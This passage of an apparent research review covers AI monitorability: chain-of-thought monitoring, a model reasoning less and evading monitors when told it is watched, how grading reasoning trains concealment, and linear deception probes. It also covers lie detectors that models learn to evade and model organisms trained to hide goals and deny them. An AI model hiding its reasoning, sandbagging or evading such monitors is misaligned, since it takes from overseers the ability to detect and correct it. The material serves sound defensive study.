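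These tests measure what a model can do on request. Astra's reasoning was still less informative than Sol's when neither model was asked to hide anything, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of the same length. The gap remained in the test about patients' opinions and in one about destructive actions, where Astra again gave reasons that did not mention what had influenced it.

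The test with the planted target gave a more troubling result. When researchers told Astra to attack the target and did not mention a monitor, its reasoning revealed the attack every time. When they added only that a monitor was reading the reasoning, without telling Astra to hide anything, it wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A similar notice made no difference in the test with dangerous-knowledge questions, so the effect was not general. Still, overseers cannot rely on a model to reason as if it were unmonitored, especially since published accounts of monitoring may end up in its training data.

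Astra did better than Sol in one respect, since monitors that saw only its actions scored higher. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Part of it came from Astra being worse at concealment. In a test that involved smuggling out confidential figures, both models succeeded, but Astra hid the figures less well.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying that its alignment tests showed a better-behaved model. In a simulation covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but Astra is also harder to monitor, so the drop could mean that it misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 90% of the cases, giving 90 flags. A later model with 45 flags may have misbehaved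 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 90 times under one that catches half. Less misbehaviour may well be the right explanation, since the best of OpenAI's monitors still caught nearly all the overt sabotage in its tests, but the number of flags alone isn't enough to confirm it.

AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, though it found the style compressed and some phrases unclear. Ordinary API users get only summaries of the reasoning, and in AISI's tests up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

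### Doing the work without writing it down

The argument that written reasoning gives inside information about a model's intent assumes that models need to write out their reasoning. Researchers measure that need by making a model answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. AISI uses competition mathematics problems and measures their difficulty by how long a strong student would take to solve them. A model's time horizon is the difficulty, in student time, at which it gets half the problems right.

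In September, OpenAI reported that AISI had estimated the horizon at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. According to 凤凰网, AISI's estimate for Astra had risen to about 40 minutes by December, while no model it had tested earlier exceeded about six. AISI cautioned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. A horizon in mathematics also does not convert directly into one for sabotage, because a maths problem that takes a student half an hour may need a single clever idea, while breaking into a company requires looking at the result of each step before choosing the next.

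When a model works without writing out its reasoning, overseers can only watch its actions.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide a long calculation inside text about something else. It gave the model coding work and a secret mathematics problem that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra often solved the problem, but a monitor for irrelevant mathematics detected the calculation every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning.

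The inference is too strong. The experiment is good evidence that Astra cannot conceal long calculations that are obviously unrelated to its task, but much weaker evidence that a harmful task which needs reasoning will produce incriminating reasoning. The monitor was looking specifically for stray mathematics, which is easy to spot in a software project. Harmful work may share most of its reasoning with legitimate work. An agent repairing a safety test, for example, can innocently write out how the test works, and an agent that meant to weaken the test could use the same notes. It would only need to leave out its final decision to weaken the test, which might take very little thought.

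### Whether greater ability explains the decline

If models become harder to monitor simply because they become more capable, developers can do little except build weaker models, but if the cause is particular training or design choices, they could make different ones.

Tomek Korbak, who studied the question at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence, but the system card describes the causes as still under investigation. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chains of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the model's increased control over its reasoning. It found that this control rose together with the model's ability to work without written reasoning.

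OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, partly supports the view that ability is responsible. It finds that models do better without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Nearly every developer wants better text prediction, regardless of its effect on monitoring.

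The same study also points to causes that developers control. Some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning out. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Astra reportedly uses a modest amount of recurrent depth, which means the model passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. OpenAI considers the effect on monitoring small.

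There are other reasons to doubt that general ability is the whole explanation. The increase from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 for Astra, the next flagship model, is more than eightfold, and Astra is not eight times better than Sol at most things. Astra's control over its reasoning also grew markedly during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. In 2025 OpenAI tracked two large training runs and found no material loss of monitorability, but warned that longer runs might be different.

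The two parts of the decline may well have different explanations. Better prediction plausibly explains much of models' growing ability to work without notes, though perhaps not a jump of that size. Their control over what the notes contain seems more likely to come from training, so developers could probably avoid instilling it. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up, but they call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

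AISI has tested models from more than one company and sees the same trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In a report in May, some of the same researchers, including Taylor, had described more than twenty ways this could happen. They also raised the possibility that future systems will store memories, or exchange them with other systems, as lists of numbers instead of the text used today. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether designs that reason without text will become dominant. If such designs do, there will be no chain of thought to read, even if the model is cooperative.

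### Why developers should not grade the reasoning

Penalising a model for writing plans to cheat in its chain of thought can train it to cheat without writing about it. Suppose that honest work on a coding task scores 0.3 points on average and cheating scores 1. If the developer subtracts a point whenever a monitor finds cheating in the reasoning, cheating that the model writes about scores 0, which is worse than honest work. Cheating without writing about it still scores 1, so training favours it.

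In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a real model under strong enough training pressure on its reasoning went on cheating but stopped stating its intention. Guan and colleagues later trained simple models under similar pressure to check that their tests would detect the loss of stated intentions, and the tests did.

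An intelligence service has a comparable problem when it acts on an intercept, since the other side may realise that someone is listening and change its codes. With a model, however, training can select for reasoning that reveals less even if the model has no information that a monitor exists.

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. That seems fair, since the effect of grading presumably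 depends on how much of it there is and what it penalises, and a small amount of accidental grading need not have the same effect as the deliberate grading by Baker and colleagues.

A model's written reasoning can also come under pressure indirectly. OpenAI notes that length limits reward a model for writing less, and that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers. A developer could even apply pressure without training on the reasoning. If it uses a monitor to compare several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, that version may be the best behaved, or it may just reveal the least in its reasoning.

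### What a clean chain of thought is worth

An incriminating chain of thought is strong but not conclusive evidence, since a model can write out a scheme and then drop it. Taylor and colleagues call written reasoning the most informative signal that monitors now have, and among the evidence most likely to persuade decision-makers to act. Levite and Dahl held a similar view of direct evidence of an enemy's plan.

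A clean chain of thought is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have caught the fault, as was true of silence from Israel's listening devices in 1973. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging on a test, and a monitor that never raises false alarms reports nothing. If the monitor would catch 99% of sandbagging, the overseer's estimate should fall to about 0.1%. If it would catch 11%, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught roughly 11% at best when Astra was told to evade it on the dangerous-knowledge questions, and a model that is trying to hide is the case an overseer would most like to rule out.

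Written reasoning also provides some of the evidence on evaluation awareness, and the same difficulty arises there. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. If the next model mentions tests in 5% of samples, it may recognise fewer of them, or it may have stopped writing about the ones it recognises.

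METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent requires. Reading the reasoning and actions together still works well for detecting overt sabotage in the models OpenAI has tested, but not for detecting sandbagging. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The alternatives it is investigating include monitors that read a model's activations, which the model produces whether or not it writes anything down.

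## Probes that detect deception from a model's activations

Anthropic's interpretability team considers monitors that read activations increasingly urgent, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The simplest such monitor is a linear probe, and many researchers have tried to build one that detects deception.

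### How a linear probe works

Building and using a probe takes five steps:

1. Researchers collect responses that they can label as honest or deceptive.
2. They run the responses through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, x.
3. They use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b. These should give high scores to tokens from deceptive responses and low scores to tokens from honest ones.
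4. To judge a new response, they score each token and take the average.
5. They run the probe on harmless text and set the threshold so that only a chosen share, such as 1%, scores above it.

For a response of n tokens, the score is

score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ + b)

where w · xⱼ means multiplying each activation of token j by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose a model had only two activations per layer, rather than the thousands in real models, and logistic regression gave the weights (2, −1) and the constant −0.5. A three-token response has the activations (1.0, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.4). The first token scores 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The others score 0.5 and 1.5, so the average is 1.0. If the threshold is set at 0.8 because only 1% of harmless responses score higher, the probe flags this response.

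Logistic regression can also turn a score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 73% for a score of 1.0. That probability depends on how common deception was in the training examples, where perhaps half were deceptive. Deception is presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so 73% probably overstates the chance that a response with that score is deceptive.

Averaging token scores works poorly on long texts. If the same three tokens appeared in a 300-token response whose other tokens scored −1 each, the average would be −0.98 and the probe would miss them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One of their remedies uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

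### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations can separate honest from deceptive examples, but that sum may have no influence on what the model writes next. It might differ between the two kinds of example because of something else, such as the tone of the instructions.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes too, as it did with the Othello-playing network. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the opposite result for hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Probes could flag them before the model had written anything, but altering the activations did not correct the answers in any of the seven models. This failure is weaker evidence than the Othello success, because a model may use the information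 in a way that a crude alteration does not affect.

A probe may work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe detects, as long as that signal continues to accompany deception. But whether the model uses the signal matters a great deal for the claim that overseers can read its plans. In Grabo's terms, a deception probe is closer to an indicator than to a report of the decision, even though the indicator is inside the model. Ashraf Marwan's last warning to Israel was also closer to an indicator, since he inferred it from rerouted airliners.

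### The Llama experiment and its correction

Much of the later work starts from an experiment in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tried two sets of training data. One consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The other used pairs of contrasting instructions, a method described in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same statement as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They leave out the last few tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from before the statement turns out true or false. Because the words are identical in both cases, the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction.

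Goldowsky-Dill's team then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in situations that looked quite unlike the training data. In one, the model acted as a trader and hid from its supervisor that it had used inside information. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The tests also included role-playing and a fictional AI with a reason to lie. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold giving a 1% false-positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still didn't consider this good enough for a robust defence.

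Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the recall figure was too high because of an error in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, meaning the probe missed more than a quarter of deceptive responses at the stated rate of false alarms. The error did not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, and the probe still ranked deceptive responses above honest ones most of the time.

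Even the corrected figure depends on which harmless text the researchers used to set the threshold. The original team saw signs that their probe responded partly to the topic of deception, whether or not the text was itself deceptive. An honest answer about insider trading may therefore trigger the probe more often than an honest answer about cooking, so a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat is a poor guide to the rate on the conversations an overseer most wants to check.

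### What a probe adds to reading the text

The same team gave GPT-4o the transcripts and asked it whether Llama had responded deceptively. The probe did about as well as GPT-4o, which had no access to the activations. So in those scenarios, the text already contained most of the information an overseer needed to detect deception.

Gao (2026) argues more generally, in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, that a probe has no information beyond the model's input and weights, because anyone who had the full input and the weights could recompute the activations. A probe can still be useful for two reasons. First, the model has already processed the text, and a probe can use the results with almost no extra computation. Second, the activations reflect the weights, which contain whatever training taught this particular model, and a monitor that reads only the text lacks them. This second advantage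 matters most when the same sentence would be a lie from one model and true from another.

Parrack and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring the benefit of probes directly, by comparing a monitor that is given only the text with one that is also given the probe's scores. They found that existing probes brought a small but encouraging improvement. According to Natarajan and colleagues, they also found that the probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, which suggests that the probes were partly detecting made-up content of any kind.

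Natarajan and colleagues found the same fault in their tests on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. In one scenario, the model was speaking for Boeing and had a reason to lie out of loyalty. It told the truth, but the standard probe flagged it as deceptive. On a set of questions where the model was under pressure to lie about well-known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

To find out why, they trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment. Across ten test sets, the mean AUROC rose from 0.689 with the standard instructions to 0.797 with the best specialised ones. Part of that gain may come from choosing the best probe for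 each test set after seeing the results, which an overseer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect cannot do.

They conclude that developers should build probes for the specific deceptions they fear instead of a universal detector. But another of their results suggests that the activations contain more information than these probes extract. When they trained a probe on examples from the same test set used to evaluate it, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Such a probe may partly rely on quirks of the test set, such as a difference in style between its honest and deceptive answers. Still, the main difficulty seems to be finding a signal that carries over from one kind of deception to another.

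Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive responses that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, tests for that. Cooney and colleagues report that both probes and detectors based on a model's answers to follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of its settings. Those failures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the model believed what it denied. Cooney and colleagues found some wrongly labelled examples in one setting, and they doubt that many of the models trained to lie for such tests held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

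Researchers tested four detectors on 31 open models, using prompts to make the models lie about trivia they knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models. That is encouraging, since overseers most need to detect lies from the most capable models. But a prompt that tells a model to lie may produce an unusually obvious signal, and the probes did much worse on models trained to keep a secret.

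Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed the problem of narrow probes with more varied data and larger probes. They assembled about 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes that read several layers and, in some designs, many tokens at once. They tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and secret instructions to do something else. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

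In the SHADE-Arena environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In the BashArena environments, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, but the gap could be large at a 1% false-positive rate. On the biggest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that followed the start of the secret task than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model. The probes were also far cheaper to run. They kept improving as the training data grew, with no sign of levelling off, so earlier probes may have performed poorly more because of their training data than because of limits on what activations can reveal.

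This is the best evidence so far that probes can add something to a record of actions, though the comparison favoured the probes because the text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become less informative. The researchers set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for the test, so the 1% false-alarm rate is exact by construction and might not hold elsewhere. In BashArena the general questions produced false alarms, so the researchers instead asked whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task, a question that an overseer in real use would have to know to ask.

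Probes can also target behaviour other than deception. Bergen and colleagues (2026) used internal representations to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its grading instead of doing the task. A probe for reward hacking could flag a model that cheats openly without saying anything false, whereas a lie detector should not.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and an overseer uses a probe with the corrected recall of 73.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million responses, the probe flags 732 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

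732 / (732 + 9,990) ≈ 7%

*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies the same reasoning to iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for people crossing borders. The detector caught about 74% of liars but also flagged about 24% of honest people. If 5% of travellers lied, only about 14% of the people it flagged would be liars.

Adding a second alarm can make warnings much more often correct. Suppose the second alarm has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the overseer acts only when both alarms fire. If their errors are independent, the second alarm also fires for 80% of the 732 deceptive responses and 5% of the 9,990 honest ones. That leaves 586 deceptive responses and 500 honest ones, so about 54% of the double alarms are correct. However, the overseer now misses 414 deceptive responses instead of 268.

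The benefit of a second alarm depends on how independent it is of the first. If the two always give the same result, even when the first is wrong, the second adds nothing. The table shows full independence, complete overlap and a case in between.

| Alarms required, per million responses | Deceptive responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 732 | 9,990 | 7% |
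| First and an independent second | 586 | 500 | 54% |
| First and a second that repeats half its false alarms | 586 | 4,995 | 10% |
| First and a second that repeats all its verdicts | 732 | 9,990 | 7% |

Overseers have a reason to combine internal and behavioural evidence even when neither is better alone, because the two may be wrong about different cases. Two monitors that read the same text may both misread an innocent joke, while a probe may make other mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where they tested ways to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the probe and text classifier together stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did. The errors were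 still not fully independent. The correlations also came from attempted attacks, so they don't show how often a probe and a text classifier would raise the same false alarm on harmless conversations.

False alarms are harder to control with agents because a probe can raise one at any step of a task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per step becomes 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, over a task with ten independent steps. An overseer who wants to limit false alarms per task therefore has to set the threshold using whole tasks. This requires many tasks, for the same reason that the 3/n bound on failures requires many tests. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless tasks will trigger an alarm, the overseer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks. A 1% limit requires at least 299.

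In one experiment, Gao tested whether monitors could predict when a small agent would follow malicious instructions planted in data it read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold fixed beforehand to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions in at least one of ten attempts. Two other monitors, set to allow 10%, raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases. The sample fell just short of the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the results do show that a probe can rank cases well and still be useless at a threshold an overseer can accept.

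### Probes as cheap first filters

False alarms do less harm if each one leads only to a closer look. By early 2026, both Anthropic and Google had built probes into systems that follow up alarms this way, but to catch users seeking dangerous help rather than models that deceive.

In Anthropic's system, a linear probe scores every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a language model trained as a classifier. The final decision combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anyone. The probe sent on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as having a language model check everything. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness.

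Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Google's work informed the probes it now uses on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In one version, Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination was slightly more accurate than the language model alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much, but it did little to stop attackers who adapted their requests to get past it.

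Detecting deception by a model is harder than detecting misuse, partly because developers have fewer realistic examples to work with. They can hire people to attack their systems and so collect thousands of examples of misuse, but they have few examples of a highly capable model lying for its own ends. They must therefore train and test deception probes mostly on lies they arranged themselves. If a probe is used as a first filter to save compute, the system also can't catch any deceptive response the probe misses, because that response never reaches the more compute-intensive monitor.

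### Training a model against the detector

A developer with a good detector will be tempted to use it in training as well, by rewarding the model less whenever the detector flags deception. The model might then become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Grading a model's written reasoning carries the same danger.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that both can happen. They trained small Llama models on questions whose true answers were in the conversation. A truthful reply earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught lost 1 point, and a lie that it missed earned 2. If the detector's recall is r, a lie picked at random is worth

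2 × (1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

on average, which is more than the truth earns only if r is below one third. Yet when the training method let the model try out many replies, it ended up lying most of the time at any recall below about 70%. The likely reason is that the model did not pick its lies at random. Training favoured whichever lies got past the detector, and these earned 2 points almost every time.

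Higher probe recall and a stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model both made honesty more likely. A method that learned only from fixed pairs of replies, without letting the model experiment, also led to much less lying. Even in one of the deceptive models, many lies still scored well above honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

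The detector in these experiments read the activations of the original model, not the model being trained. The trained models could therefore evade it only by choosing different words. The results don't show whether a model could learn to lie without being caught by a detector that reads its own activations. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors with recall above 90% and keeping at least one other monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.

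## Detecting lies that the transcript cannot reveal

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the true answers were in the conversation, so a careful reader could have caught every lie without seeing the model's activations. The case for access to the model's internals is stronger when nothing in the conversation contradicts the lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to steer certain customers towards Bird Labs, an invented company that rents out computer chips, and to deny having any such goal. They asked this model about the goal, and also asked another model that did not have it. Both denied it, and someone who read only the two conversations could not have told which model was lying. A probe on the models' activations told the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the true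 denials.

Overseers should be most likely to need a model's internals to detect lying in cases like this one. Whether they needed them here depends on what else they could have examined and how anyone knew which denial was the lie.

### Lies that a reader can check

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when the conversation itself contains clear evidence against it. They call every other knowing falsehood, including a model's denial of a hidden goal, introspective, because an outsider has to know something about the model to recognise it.

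A monitor can catch some lies using common knowledge, even when the transcript contains no evidence against them. In a July 2026 lie-detection contest, for example, one model said that Somalia was a delicious pasta. EleutherAI, a research group that entered the contest, was surprised by how well this approach worked. Its text-only method used a small language model to answer each question, break the suspect model's reply into factual claims and check them. It reached an average AUROC of 0.926 across the contest's public tests. Adding evidence from inside the suspect models raised the average only to 0.945. Each of the five simple probes the group tested scored lies below honest answers on at least one new dataset.

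The contest favoured text monitors, as EleutherAI acknowledges, because a judge could check most of the lies without understanding the model's goals. A model with a secret belief it never put into words might have escaped detection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a comparison across seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal.

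### How anyone knows that a model is lying

To score a lie detector, researchers need examples already labelled as lies or honest statements. Labelling introspective lies requires knowing what the model believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack enough examples they can label with confidence.

A model can produce falsehoods without any plan to mislead, which makes detection harder. Smith and his co-authors at Google DeepMind borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be closer to the opossum. A detector of deceptive plans that did not flag such a model might be working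 properly.

Role-playing also makes it hard to tell from a transcript whether a model is lying. In one test from MASK, a widely used set of honesty questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. It described its rigid posture and steady voice, then promised the president that all the documents were secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and there was no real person to deceive. When the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing in such scenarios, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

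Telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, had a more lasting effect, and the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini was not lying when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

Labelling errors can make a bad lie detector look better than a good one. If 100 answers are labelled as lies but the model believed 30 of them, a perfect detector would flag only 70 and appear to miss almost a third. A detector that merely responded to the style of role-playing might flag all 100.

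Label errors on this scale do occur. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information. The review changed roughly a quarter of the labels. They trained language models to answer "Did you lie?", and these models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Bad labels may explain part of that gap.

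Another explanation is that a model may lack information about why it did something. In one setting, a star beside an option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave other reasons for the choice. If the part of the computation that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's influence, the explanation was false but the model wasn't lying. A detector that compares a model's words with its beliefs would find no mismatch. Lie detectors can therefore miss some unfaithful reasoning, even with perfect access to the activations.

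Researchers could avoid some of these problems by counting only lies that the model admits to in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but point out that it leaves no examples of silent deception to test on. A detector that only recognised written talk of deception would then look as good as one that recognised deception itself.

### Model organisms with verified beliefs

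Cooney and colleagues set out to build model organisms that clearly believed the opposite of what they said. They doubted existing ones because of a survey of seven families and their own tests. In those tests, one model that had been trained to secretly assume its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new tasks.

They built 13 organisms of their own, of seven kinds, with most kinds built on two versions of Qwen. For each kind, they wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour and collected the model's responses to it. Another model made small corrections to the responses, and they then trained the original model on them without the prompt. One organism secretly believed its user was a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about visiting a bakery into French, it chose feminine endings and explained in its reasoning that the user was female. When the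 user asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

The researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning stated the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, they also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases with the older version of Qwen and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms, which deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

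They then compared detectors on these trained lies and on lies they had instructed models to tell. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flagged and the share of honest answers it did not flag, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
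| Probe on the answer, using the 2025 method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yes/no probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detectors improve with model ability, but the researchers tested this only on prompted lies, so it offers little reassurance about trained ones. Balanced accuracy somewhat overstates how badly the probes did on trained lies, since both still had an AUROC of 0.75. Much of the fall in balanced accuracy came from thresholds that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary conversations, which did not suit the new ones. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and clears 99% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it usually scores lies higher than honest answers.

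Training seems to have caused the drop in accuracy for the probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?". When a model got the gender secret from a prompt instead of from training, that probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The other two detectors did poorly even with the prompted secret. A real hidden goal would probably come from training, so the trained lies are the more relevant test.

A judge that read the models' chains of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison unfairly favoured this judge, because the researchers had kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed.

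Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about beliefs, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They found the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

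They also point out that all such tests are circular, because researchers must already have caught a lie in some other way to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can detect, which may be the easier ones. Knowing how a model was trained partly solves this problem, but training does not always instil the intended belief, as shown by the organism that kept assuming its user was a man.

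### Larger probes on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues reached a more hopeful result a few months later, partly by testing better probes on seven of the same organisms. They trained the probes only on falsehoods that could be identified from the conversation or common knowledge, because labelling these doesn't require investigating what a particular model believes. In many of their examples, a model answers a question truthfully or falsely, someone asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. Each reply is a lie in one of its two cases, so a probe cannot succeed by learning that "yes" means lying. An audit found that about 0.7% of the labels were wrong.

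Their most powerful design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six of the model's layers over the last exchange of a conversation. As in the sabotage tests, they add a question, here "Did you respond truthfully?", and compare the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" answers.

The sabotage tests are weak evidence about detecting introspective lies, even though the best probe slightly outperformed monitors that read only an agent's actions. The agents' secret instructions were in their prompts, which these monitors could not see, while the probe read the activations of an agent that had been given the instructions. Anyone who could read the full prompt would have known about the hidden task without a probe or a monitor.

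Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models from Chinese developers sometimes make false statements. On every model but the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the written answers without seeing activations, so the lies were hidden only from overseers who lacked a well-informed judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues also excluded 81–92% of each model's answers because the judge did not find them clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

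The hidden-goal test is closer to what an auditor would face. It used eight organisms, the seven from Cooney and colleagues and the Bird Labs model. When the researchers asked about the hidden goals, each organism falsely denied having its own and truthfully denied having the others'. The researchers removed the reasoning before applying the probe. The table also includes a simpler method, self-report, which uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was truthful.

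| What the organism hid | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| An animal-welfare agenda | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering researchers from Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
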